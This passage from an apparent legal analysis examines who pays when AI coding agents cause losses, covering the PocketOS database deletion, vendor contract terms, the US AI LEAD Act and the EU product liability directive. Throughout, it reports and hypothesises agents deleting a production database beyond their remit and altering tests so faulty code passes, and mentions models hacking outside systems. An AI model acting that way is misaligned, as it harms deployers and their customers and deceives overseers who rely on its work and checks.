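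PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a 27 April post in which Crane said Railway's chief executive had told him of the recovery. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirmed that PocketOS had all its data again. He explained that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable. The recovered data probably came from the separate backups, although he doesn't say so outright.

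Three days later, Leib (2026) also reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* that both companies said the data was back. Crane had contacted lawyers before the recovery, but no lawsuit or settlement appears to have followed. After the recovery, PocketOS could have claimed mainly the cost of the disruption, such as staff time and any refunds to its customers.

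### What PocketOS could recover from Cursor's maker

Crane did not say which contract PocketOS had with Anysphere. If PocketOS was on the standard terms, it had accepted the code "as is". Schneider (2025) reported in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Anysphere had added a clause in June 2025 making users bear all the risks of its suggestions. Under the current standard cap, a company paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200.

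The current terms also have a clause on automatic execution, a feature that lets the agent run code without a person's approval. A user who turns it on accepts all the resulting risks and is responsible for suitable safeguards and testing. If PocketOS had turned the feature on and the clause was already in force, Anysphere would have a strong defence.

PocketOS's best argument might be that Anysphere broke a promise about safety. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying live systems. Under an agreement like the current business one, Anysphere promises that its service will substantially match its documentation, and PocketOS could argue that the service did not. Anysphere could reply that the documentation said only that the guardrails "can" stop such commands, not that they always will.

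Even a successful claim for breach might recover little. The business agreement excludes liability for lost data, revenue and profits, and makes the customer responsible for its own backups. Proof of gross negligence would remove the 12-month cap but, under the agreement's text, not the exclusion of lost data and profits. To recover those losses, PocketOS would also need a court to refuse to enforce the exclusion.

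### What PocketOS could recover from Railway and Anthropic

Railway sold hosting, not an AI coding tool, but its contract has the same basic structure. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (updated 29 January 2026) makes the customer responsible for keeping backups, excludes liability for losses from missing data, and caps other damages at 12 months' fees. PocketOS may instead have been on Railway's ordinary *Terms of Service*, which also limit damages and require customers to cover some claims by third parties.

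Neither the exclusion nor the cap in the enterprise agreement applies to damages from gross negligence. To argue gross negligence, PocketOS could point out that Railway gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on its website, whereas a program that sent the same command directly deleted the volume at once. Railway was also promoting a service that connects AI agents to its platform, and Crane says Railway had posted about that service the day before the incident.

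This difference affected at least one customer besides PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions on the website and that the direct command was immediate and permanent. The employee also quoted a warning to that effect from Railway's documentation. The thread therefore supports both sides, since it suggests that Railway knew about the difference and had told customers.

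Responsibility for the token is also disputed. Crane complained that Railway's tokens gave unrestricted access and that nothing warned PocketOS of this when it created one. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to direct commands. A court could conclude that the design made a serious mistake too easy, but it would probably hesitate to call this an extreme lack of care, especially since Railway recovered the data.

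If PocketOS used Claude only through Cursor, it probably had no contract with Anthropic for that use. Anthropic's liability cap would then not limit PocketOS's claim, and PocketOS would have no contractual promise from Anthropic to enforce. Anysphere's business agreement disclaims warranties on behalf of its AI model suppliers, but gives only Anysphere's affiliates, not those suppliers, the right to enforce its limits on liability.

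PocketOS could therefore try to sue Anthropic for negligence, without a liability cap. Anthropic could reply that other people's decisions about the tool, the token and the backups caused the deletion. The economic loss rule might also defeat the claim, unless a court treated the deleted data as damaged property, which would be harder to argue after a full recovery of the data.

Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for all "Actions", which they define to include software manipulation and interactions with other systems. If PocketOS had used Claude Code on a consumer plan instead, that definition would have covered the deletion almost exactly, and the liability cap would also have applied.

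The rental businesses had contracts with PocketOS, so they could have claimed against it for the lost weekend. The intellectual property indemnities from Anysphere and Railway would not have covered those claims. PocketOS could have owed its customers money for a mistake that involved three larger suppliers and recovered almost none of it from them.

### The vendors' reasons and Treude's objection

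Anthropic and Anysphere tell users that the limits on liability are essential and that they would not offer the service on the same terms without them. Anthropic adds that AI models are still improving in accuracy, reliability and safety. A reasonable economic argument supports the limits. A vendor that charges $20 or $200 a month usually doesn't know what a subscriber's program is for. If it had to pay for every loss, it would need to raise prices for everyone, restrict some uses or inspect its customers' work. The terms also fit the view that the deployer should pay because it decides how much to delegate and keeps the savings.

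Treude objects that the terms treat delegation to an agent as ordinary use, so the user is responsible for the result no matter how many steps the agent took without supervision. He thinks this made sense when the tool suggested a few lines and a programmer decided whether to keep them. It is less convincing when an agent plans a task, changes many files and deploys the result, because the user has the same duty to check work that is now harder to check.

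He instead proposes distinguishing between starting a task, approving a plan, making a change and releasing it. Tools would record the prompts, commands and model version behind each change, so that a company could trace how the final code was produced. He also notes that developers may see the terms only when they create an account, and that the products rarely remind them of their duties while they work.

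The objection needs some qualification, because Anthropic's definition of "Actions" and Anysphere's clause on automatic execution both address delegation directly and put the risk on the user. Treude's paper sets out a research agenda and does not argue that vendors should bear a particular share of the losses. Dividing a task into stages would not by itself determine who pays for a failure at each one.

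His point about checking is stronger when an agent games a test. Under the vendors' terms, the invoicing firm would still be responsible for the code, even though the agent had altered the test the firm relied on. A duty to review is reasonable for code that a person can inspect in a few minutes, but much less so when the vendor sells and the deployer buys the agent so that nobody has to read every change.

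## The case for making AI vendors strictly liable, and the bills that would do it

Some lawyers, legislators and campaigners think the vendors' contracts put the loss on the wrong company. They want whoever supplies a defective AI system to pay for the harm the defect causes, even if the supplier took every reasonable precaution. For a coding agent, the supplier could be the model developer, the tool maker or both.

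### Why the vendor should pay

The main argument is that the vendor creates the behaviour. Whether a model tends to game tests depends largely on its training, and a business subscribing to an agent usually can't retrain the model. The vendor is also better placed to notice a pattern. The invoicing firm might find one altered test and assume it was an accident, while the vendor may have thousands of similar reports. The vendor can change the model or tool once for everyone, whereas its customers would each have to pay someone to look for altered tests.

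Supporters add that the vendor can spread the cost among its customers. A vendor with 200,000 business subscribers that paid $20 million a year in claims could recover the money by charging each subscriber $100 more a year, whereas a single loss of $400,000 might ruin the wholesaler. An agent that often caused losses would also become more expensive than a reliable one, which would give buyers a reason to switch.

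American judges reasoned similarly when they developed strict liability for manufactured goods. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle had exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote separately that the manufacturer should pay even without proof of carelessness, because it could best guard against such accidents and spread the cost among its buyers. The court adopted strict liability in 1963.

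The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, apply the argument about incentives to AI. In a one-page summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, they argue that liability would lead companies to put safety ahead of a quick release. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, agrees in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* that accountability belongs with the AI companies. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

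### Three kinds of product defect

American law recognises three kinds of product defect, summarised in the American Law Institute's influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle from a sound production line. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving that design out makes the product unreasonably unsafe. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

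A claimant could argue that gaming is a manufacturing defect, since vendors don't intend their agents to falsify tests. But customers who use the same version generally get the same model, so the agent that altered the invoicing test was not a faulty copy. A court would probably look at how the vendor had designed and trained the model.

Gaming tests therefore looks more like a design defect. The claimant would need to identify a reasonable alternative, such as different training or a tool that locks test files until a person unlocks them. A competing agent that rarely games tests would be useful evidence that a safer design was possible. The vendor might answer that the change would make its agent worse at legitimate work, because some tests need correcting. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, says courts weigh an alleged defect against how a fix would affect the product,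 as Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports.

This is awkward for supporters of strict liability, because asking whether a vendor should have chosen a better design is close to asking whether it took reasonable care. California and some other states also let a claimant prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Few users expect an agent to falsify a test, but courts tend to reserve this approach for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience.

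A failure-to-warn claim would depend on what the vendor knew and disclosed. A firm would not learn from a notice that AI makes mistakes that the agent may alter the tests meant to catch them. A vendor that published how often its agent games tests would have a better defence. Under the *Restatement*, however, a warning does not excuse a design that the vendor could reasonably have made safer.

All of these claims require a court to treat the agent as a product. Haykel's policy report on harm from AI agents, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), notes that American courts have typically classified standalone software as a service. That may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court let a product liability claim proceed over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court was willing to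 treat the app as a product because the claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed.

A coding agent adds a further difficulty because the wholesaler's loss came from the invoicing program and only indirectly from the agent. The vendor is like the maker of a factory machine that made a faulty part, and the claimant would have to trace the harm through the part to the machine. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Supporters of strict liability have therefore turned to legislation.

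### What the AI LEAD Act would do

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a right to sue in federal court. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which would probably include both Anthropic and Anysphere. A claimant could bring four kinds of claim against a developer:

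| Claim | What the claimant must prove, besides causation | Carelessness required? |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | A lack of reasonable care in the design and, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable, a reasonable alternative | Yes |
| Inadequate warning | A lack of reasonable care in warning of a risk that the developer knew of or should have foreseen | Yes |
| Broken express warranty | The system did not match a specific promise or description | No |
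| Defective condition | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse | No |

The bill's definition of "design" includes training, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a tendency to game tests would count as part of the design even if the vendor never intended it. But a design claim requires proof of carelessness. To hold the vendor strictly liable, a claimant would have to argue that the tendency is a defective condition. The vendor would reply that this is a design claim under another name and should still require proof of carelessness. The bill does not settle who is right, so it might be much less strict in practice than its supporters hope.

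Its definition of harm is a bigger departure from existing law because it includes financial injury as well as physical injury, property damage and emotional distress. The wholesaler's $400,000 loss would qualify, although the economic loss rule would normally bar a tort claim for it.

It is less clear that the wholesaler could sue. The bill's definition of a claimant includes companies, and a section heading mentions "harm to business or consumer". But the clause that creates the right to sue lists only the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Read literally, that clause would leave a company with no right of its own to sue for a loss the bill recognises.

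The bill largely protects deployers. A deployer becomes liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the AI system or causes harm by intentionally misusing it. Using a coding agent to write invoicing software is an intended use, so neither condition would apply. If the vendor is part of the lawsuit and can pay, the court must dismiss such a deployer from the case if it asks. If the vendor is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the claimant may hold the deployer liable in the vendor's place, and the deployer can try to recover the money from the vendor.

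The definition of an AI system is very broad. It covers software that facilitates decisions using "algorithmic or computational methods", even static ones. Read literally, that might include the invoicing program itself and make the invoicing firm a developer too. The sponsors probably did not intend this.

The bill would also override some contract terms that vendors now use. A developer's contract could not waive a deployer's rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability, including liability under state law, for harm the bill covers. Anthropic's arbitration clause and both companies' bans on class actions would probably fail. A cap of 12 months' fees might survive if a court found it reasonable. If the court found it unreasonable, the invoicing firm, whose contract capped its recovery at $12,000, could pursue its full $50,000 loss if it had a valid claim.

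Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. They could also seek their lawyers' fees. The law would apply to any suit filed after its passage, even if the harm occurred earlier. States could keep or adopt stronger protections.

None of these proposals is law. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks bills, still listed the AI LEAD Act as "Introduced" in late August 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Durbin is retiring from the Senate at the same time.

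### The Senate's response to hacking by AI agents

Hawley returned to the subject at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes his argument that AI agents are "a product" and that their makers should be responsible if a reckless design lets an agent crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. Recklessness is much harder to prove than a defect, so this was not a proposal for strict liability.

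The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill as an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Whoever operates an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. An agent that gamed a test while writing an invoicing program would not normally fall under either rule.

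*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) refers to plans to introduce it. Congress has not passed it.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to go further and adopt strict liability. According to LaCasse, Ohm would apply it to developers and deployers, but only for deaths and serious physical injuries connected to an AI-related cyber incident. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel stayed closer to President Trump's position and emphasised competition with China.

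Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by their agents, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

### State bills and federal attempts to override them

Some state legislators have proposed similar rules. In Illinois, Senator Rachel Ventura introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* on 5 February 2026. The bill, which closely follows the AI LEAD Act, would allow claims for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. It would also make deployers liable as developers if they substantially change a system or intentionally misuse it. It is unclear how far the bill has advanced since then.

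A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI, if the same conduct by a human would have been a legal wrong. The legislature ended that year's session without passing it.

Congress could pass a law overriding state rules, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

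Members of Congress have since circulated several drafts:

- The Trump America AI Act, a Senate draft from March 2026, would give AI developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that it would override certain state AI rules while permitting stronger protections, and might leave general consumer protection law largely intact.
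- The Great American AI Act, a House draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, dates from June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.
- In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for AI developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws.

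The effect on claims over defective code would depend on the wording. A federal law that displaced only AI-specific rules could endanger California's ban on blaming the AI but leave contract and negligence claims in place. Congress has enacted none of these drafts. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing after the November midterm elections, although the new Congress could create a federal standard. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that favours light regulation.

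### The British review

The United Kingdom already has strict product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether software supplied online counts. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, announced a review of the regime in 2025, partly because of software and AI. It planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026, and Parliament would have to enact any changes. If Britain followed the European Union in counting software as a product but changed nothing else, the Act would help a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot but not the wholesaler, because it covers only death, injury and damage to property meant for private use. The Act also excuses a producer that could not have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI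 vendor would struggle to use that defence for gaming, because researchers have documented it widely.

### Lawsuits over faulty AI output

Two lawsuits against OpenAI test whether a vendor must pay when its AI produces bad work. Both involve mainly financial harm, though neither concerns code.

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued over the conduct of a policyholder, Dela Torre, who had settled a disability benefits dispute with the company in January 2024. National Law Review's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) recounts that she asked ChatGPT after her lawyers told her the settlement was binding. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT's answers persuaded her that her lawyers had misled her and that she could try to undo the settlement. She then made 58 court filings in just under a year with ChatGPT's help, and some allegedly cited cases that do not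 exist.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abusing the court process and practising law without a licence. It wants damages and an order stopping OpenAI's tools from giving legal assistance in Illinois. Nippon resembles a third party harmed by an agent's code, since its claims do not rest on a contract with OpenAI. Nippon also avoids suing under product liability, which usually would not cover its legal costs. But a claim for interfering with a contract normally requires proof that the defendant knew of the contract and meant to disrupt it. Nippon may find it hard to show that OpenAI knew what one user had typed into a chatbot.

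The second case, *Craddock v. OpenAI*, is closer to a deployer suing its vendor. The owner of a bridal design business bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025 and used it to draft confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers. According to the Daily Journal, she alleges that the agreements were incomplete and inconsistent, and left her intellectual property exposed. She accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting what ChatGPT could do, failing to warn customers and breaking consumer protection laws. She also claims breach of contract, because ChatGPT had "signed" a promise to tell the truth.

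The *National Law Review* described Nippon's suit as newly filed in March 2026. Craddock filed hers in a federal court in California on 7 July 2026, and the court assigned it to a magistrate judge. Neither report describes a ruling, so the cases don't yet show whether courts will accept the claimants' arguments.

### Objections and replies

Vendors can object that they don't write the requirements or decide when to release the software. If the invoicing firm never mentions that it sells to customers in Japan, the vendor can hardly prevent a rounding error in yen. This is a strong argument against making vendors pay for every bug. The objection is weaker when the agent games a check, because the deployer released the software relying on a test result that the agent had falsified. The argument about the vendor's control supports a rule limited to gaming much better than a rule covering all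 defective code.

Critics also worry that deployers would grow careless if someone else paid. One reply is to divide the loss according to fault, as *When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) proposes for AI tools that lawyers use. In an appeal the paper discusses, a court removed a lawyer who had admitted that a Thomson Reuters AI research tool fabricated quotations. The lawyer lost the fee, while Thomson Reuters was not named in any proceeding. The proposal would hold such a vendor strictly liable if it could feasibly have designed a tool that did not fabricate, but would reduce the award if the lawyer had failed to check the work. The same approach could reduce the award to a deployer that never looked at its tests, though a design that prevents a coding agent from gaming tests may be harder to identify.

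The AI LEAD Act does not fully adopt this solution. A deployer that releases code without reading it has neither modified nor intentionally misused the agent, so a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the suit if the vendor could pay. The customer could still sue the deployer under their contract, subject to the usual caps on liability. An injured third party would need a negligence claim under state law.

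Open models, which anyone can download and run, pose another problem because the developer may be a small group with no money or a foreign company that ignores American judgments. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, but not to keep any money there. Its main remedy is to make the deployer liable in the developer's place, which protects the claimant only if the deployer can pay. Making deployers liable also gives businesses a reason to prefer large commercial vendors, even where an open model is equally good.

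The hardest objection to answer is that product liability generally excludes purely financial losses, which are the losses bad business software causes most often. Even if every court accepted that a coding agent was a product, the wholesaler could not normally use product liability to recover its unbilled $400,000. The AI LEAD Act's definition would address this by extending strict liability to financial harm. However, a vendor that charges $1,000 a month would then face claims hundreds of times its monthly fee, which is the exposure vendors' liability caps are meant to prevent. Limiting strict liability to death and serious injury, as Ohm suggests for cyber incidents, would avoid much of that exposure, but the wholesaler would still have only its contract with the invoicing firm and the $30,000 cap.

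## How European product liability law treats software and AI from December 2026

The European Union has already enacted part of what the sponsors of the AI LEAD Act want. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harm from defective software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 directive. Member states must implement it through their own laws, so a claimant sues under German or Croatian law, for example, rather than the directive itself. Article 3 generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than the directive, so the main rules should be much the same across the Union.

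### Who counts as the manufacturer of software

The 1985 directive covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether that included a program supplied without a disc or a device. Article 4(1) of the new directive lists software as a product. According to recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this applies whether people install the software or use it online by subscription. The same recital treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

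Under Article 4(10), a manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has another firm design or make it, or sells it under their own name or trademark. A company that puts its brand on another firm's AI agent is therefore strictly liable for injuries the agent causes, but not for money it loses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. The definition also includes businesses that make products for their own use. A delivery company that writes the software for its robots is a manufacturer even if it never sells the software, so a pedestrian hit by a robot could claim against the company without proving it was careless.

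If the manufacturer is outside the Union, Article 8 lets the injured person also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative within it. A distributor becomes liable if the injured person can't identify any such company in the Union and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. An app store can be liable on the same terms, but only if its presentation of the app would lead an average consumer to think the store, or a trader under its control, provides it.

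Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a code library is therefore not liable for its defects, but a company that builds the library into a product it sells is, according to recital 15. This matters for deployers because coding agents often add open-source libraries to a program, sometimes without anyone at the company choosing them. The exemption is less certain to cover open AI models, because a business may give its model away to attract customers for paid services, and some model licences restrict the freedom to use, modify and redistribute the software that recital 14 requires.

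### What makes software defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because the test concerns safety rather than usefulness, a photo app that does not open is probably not defective. An app that destroys its user's photographs probably is, because the directive protects private data. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses of the product, its ability to learn after release, and safety rules such as the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.

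Several of these provisions would help a claimant whose loss began when an agent gamed a test. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour is responsible for behaviour that causes harm, so a vendor is unlikely to escape liability by saying it never meant its agent to alter tests. Under recital 31, much as under the American *Restatement*, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Article 7(3) favours the vendor by barring courts from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists, such as a rival agent that rarely games tests.

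It is still unclear how much safety the public may expect from an AI system. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* quotes Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor in Swansea, who asks what people should expect of a program "that learns by itself" and says that proving a defect is hard enough with a normal product. Articles 9 and 10 make proof easier by giving claimants access to evidence and allowing courts to presume some facts.

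### Who may claim, and for what damage

Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons (people, not companies). The claimant need not have bought the product. An insurer that has paid the injured person may take over the claim, and an organisation may sue on behalf of a group.

Article 6 restricts the kinds of damage that count:

| Loss caused by defective software | Covered? | Reason |
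|---|---|---|
| An infusion pump injures a patient | Yes | Personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| An app ruins a laptop that its owner uses at home and for work | Yes | Property counts unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes |
| A faulty controller spoils a company's frozen food | No | The claimant is a company, and the food is purely business property |
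| An app destroys private photographs | Yes | Data counts if its owner does not use it for professional purposes |
| An app destroys photographs that their owner also uses for work | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| A program leaves items off a company's invoices | No | The claimant is a company, and the loss is purely economic |

A claimant who proves one of the covered kinds of damage can recover all the material losses that follow from it, including financial ones such as an injured patient's lost wages. National law determines whether the patient can also recover for pain and suffering.

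The new rules set no minimum claim and no cap on total liability. The 1985 directive excluded the first €500 of property damage and let states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. Germany set its cap at €85 million. In its entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister (2026), the German industry federation BDI objected to removing liability limits. It argues that the reform as a whole shifts a balanced system against industry and invites abusive lawsuits.

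### Defences, updates and contract terms

A manufacturer of ordinary goods can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. A firm that sells an app with no defects in January and releases a defective, agent-written update in June is liable for the update. It is also liable if the app becomes unsafe because the firm never supplied a necessary security update, but not if it supplied the update and the user failed to install it.

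Like the British Act, the directive excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew, so the defence is as unlikely to succeed for gaming as it is in Britain. An ordinary bug that another test would have caught also counts as discoverable. States may withhold this defence, and Finland plans to keep withholding it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws.

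The biggest difference from the American position is that a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. Article 15 bars such terms, along with national laws that would have the same effect. The disclaimers and caps that protect software sellers from their customers therefore have no effect on a product liability claim. The same applies to free products if the company supplied them in the course of business. A court may still reduce the award if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm.

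Claimants have three years to sue from the date they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### How the rules apply to a coding agent

The European Union's directive does not mention coding agents, and no court has applied it yet, but the deployer's position is fairly clear. A business that releases an app under its own name is the app's manufacturer, whether its employees, a contractor or an agent wrote the code. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) objects that this could leave the user of an agent with disproportionate liability for flaws that the user could not reasonably have detected, but strict liability has always had that effect. A car manufacturer, for example, pays for an undetected crack in a supplier's part. The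 manufacturer can usually try to recover the money from the supplier, but it is less clear that a deployer can recover it from an AI vendor.

The best argument for holding the vendor liable is that the agent is itself a defective product. Freshfields, a law firm, expects that the provider of an AI system will typically count as its manufacturer. The vendor could reply that it provides a service, which the directive excludes. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), from the European Law Institute, an independent research body, proposes deciding this by asking who is mainly using the software. Its criteria are who chooses the software, who determines when it runs, who enters the instructions and who checks the results. In its comparison, a person driving their own car uses a product, while a taxi passenger receives a service.

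On these criteria, a firm that subscribes to Claude Code or Cursor looks like the driver. It picks the agent, gives it tasks and is supposed to review the code, so the agent is a product in its hands. If a vendor instead took an order for a finished program and managed the agent itself, it would be more like a software contractor and might count as a manufacturer of all or part of the program.

Recital 13 also complicates claims over agent-written code, because it excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", from the definition of a product, and an agent's output is mostly source code. But a claimant who argues that the agent is defective does not need the code to be a product as well. The European Law Institute draws a similar distinction using the example of a skin remedy that should stay on for eight minutes. The exclusion applies if a social media site merely displays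 a user's post that wrongly recommends eight hours, but not if the site's AI generates the same advice, because the system's own operation then caused the injury. Code that an agent generates resembles the AI-generated advice.

The claimant would still have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A single bug probably would not show this, since nobody expects an agent to write perfect code. A tendency to falsify tests is more likely to show it, because it disables the check that should have protected the app's users. The vendor might then dispute causation by arguing that an employee of the deployer approved the change. The European Law Institute sees causation as a likely obstacle where an AI system's output only prompted a human decision. Causation should be easier to prove if the agent merged the code without approval or misled the person who approved it.

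A claimant could argue instead that the code is a defective component of the deployer's app and that the vendor manufactured it. Raphael Brenner argues in a 2024 article, summarised by the blog KI-Codex, that a developer who hands over source code can be liable as a component manufacturer once another company turns that code into a product. That reasoning fits a human contractor better than an AI vendor, because the vendor supplied a tool and never saw the code, while the deployer gave the instructions and, under the usual terms, owns the result. A company that sells a lathe is not normally the manufacturer of the parts its customers make with it. The analogy is weaker for an agent that turns a one-sentence instruction into a whole program, and a court could still decide that the vendor manufactured the code.

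The component rule is easier to apply between two vendors. Anysphere's Cursor can run on Anthropic's models, so Anysphere would be the manufacturer of the agent and Anthropic the manufacturer of its main component. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, Article 8 would make both companies liable. Anthropic would have a defence if the defect resulted from Anysphere's design or instructions. The same rule applies when a deployer builds a model into its own product. In MLex's example of an automated car, the model's developer would be liable alongside the car manufacturer unless the model was free and open-source.

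### An app that corrupts a consumer's photographs

Suppose a firm in Munich sells a photo storage app for €3 a month. In March 2027 it tells its coding agent to make each picture take up less space. A test that compares the pictures before and after keeps failing, so the agent changes the test to compare only the file names. The firm releases the update, which turns 6,000 of a customer's family photographs into unreadable files. The customer pays a data recovery company €900 to recover most of them from an old phone.

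The customer can claim the €900 from the firm without proving carelessness. A term limiting the firm's liability to a year's fees (€36) has no effect. The permanently lost pictures are unlikely to add much to the claim, because national law sets their value and German law generally does not compensate this kind of sentimental loss. According to recital 20, there would be no material loss to recover if the customer had kept a free backup. A customer who also used the photographs for work would recover nothing for them under the directive.

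A claim of €900 is not worth a long lawsuit, but the same update could affect thousands of people, and consumer organisations in the Union can bring collective actions for compensation. If the update caused 20,000 customers similar losses, the firm would owe €18 million. A small firm might be unable to pay that, which would give the customers good reason to claim that the agent was defective too. If they succeeded, the firm and the vendor would be jointly and severally liable, so each customer could recover the full amount from either.

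If the firm compensated its customers, Article 14 would allow it to pursue others that are also liable, in accordance with national law. But the vendor would rely on the liability cap in its contract with the firm, because Article 15 overrides contractual limits only in relation to the injured person. Article 12(2) allows a manufacturer to waive its claim against a small software company that supplied a defective component. The directive doesn't expressly bar larger suppliers from asking for such waivers, although one could infer a bar from Article 12(2). That inference might not help the firm anyway, because the vendor's agent may not be a component. The firm could therefore pay €18 million to its customers and recover only a year's fees from the vendor.

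### Invoicing software that costs a company money

Suppose the wholesaler in the earlier example is a Dutch company and loses €400,000 because agent-written software leaves items off its bills. Whatever caused the error in the agent's code, the directive gives the wholesaler no claim against the invoicing firm or the vendor. The company is not a natural person, and under recital 24 pure economic loss does not by itself create liability.

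Any one of these exclusions would defeat the claim. A self-employed trader is a natural person but would still be claiming pure economic loss. If the program had deleted the trader's accounts instead of underbilling, the directive would still exclude the loss because the data was in professional use. Even a consumer would recover nothing under the directive for money lost through a faulty budgeting app. The European Law Institute gives a similar example of investment software that reduces someone's assets.

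The wholesaler must therefore rely on its contract with the invoicing firm or on national tort law, neither of which the directive changes. Its prospects vary by country. German courts scrutinise standard terms between businesses more strictly than American courts usually do, so they might not enforce a liability cap in the firm's terms. French law allows claims for pure economic loss caused by fault more readily than German law, but a customer must generally sue the other party to its contract in contract rather than tort. None of these routes makes the AI vendor strictly liable for the €400,000.

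### What changes for vendors

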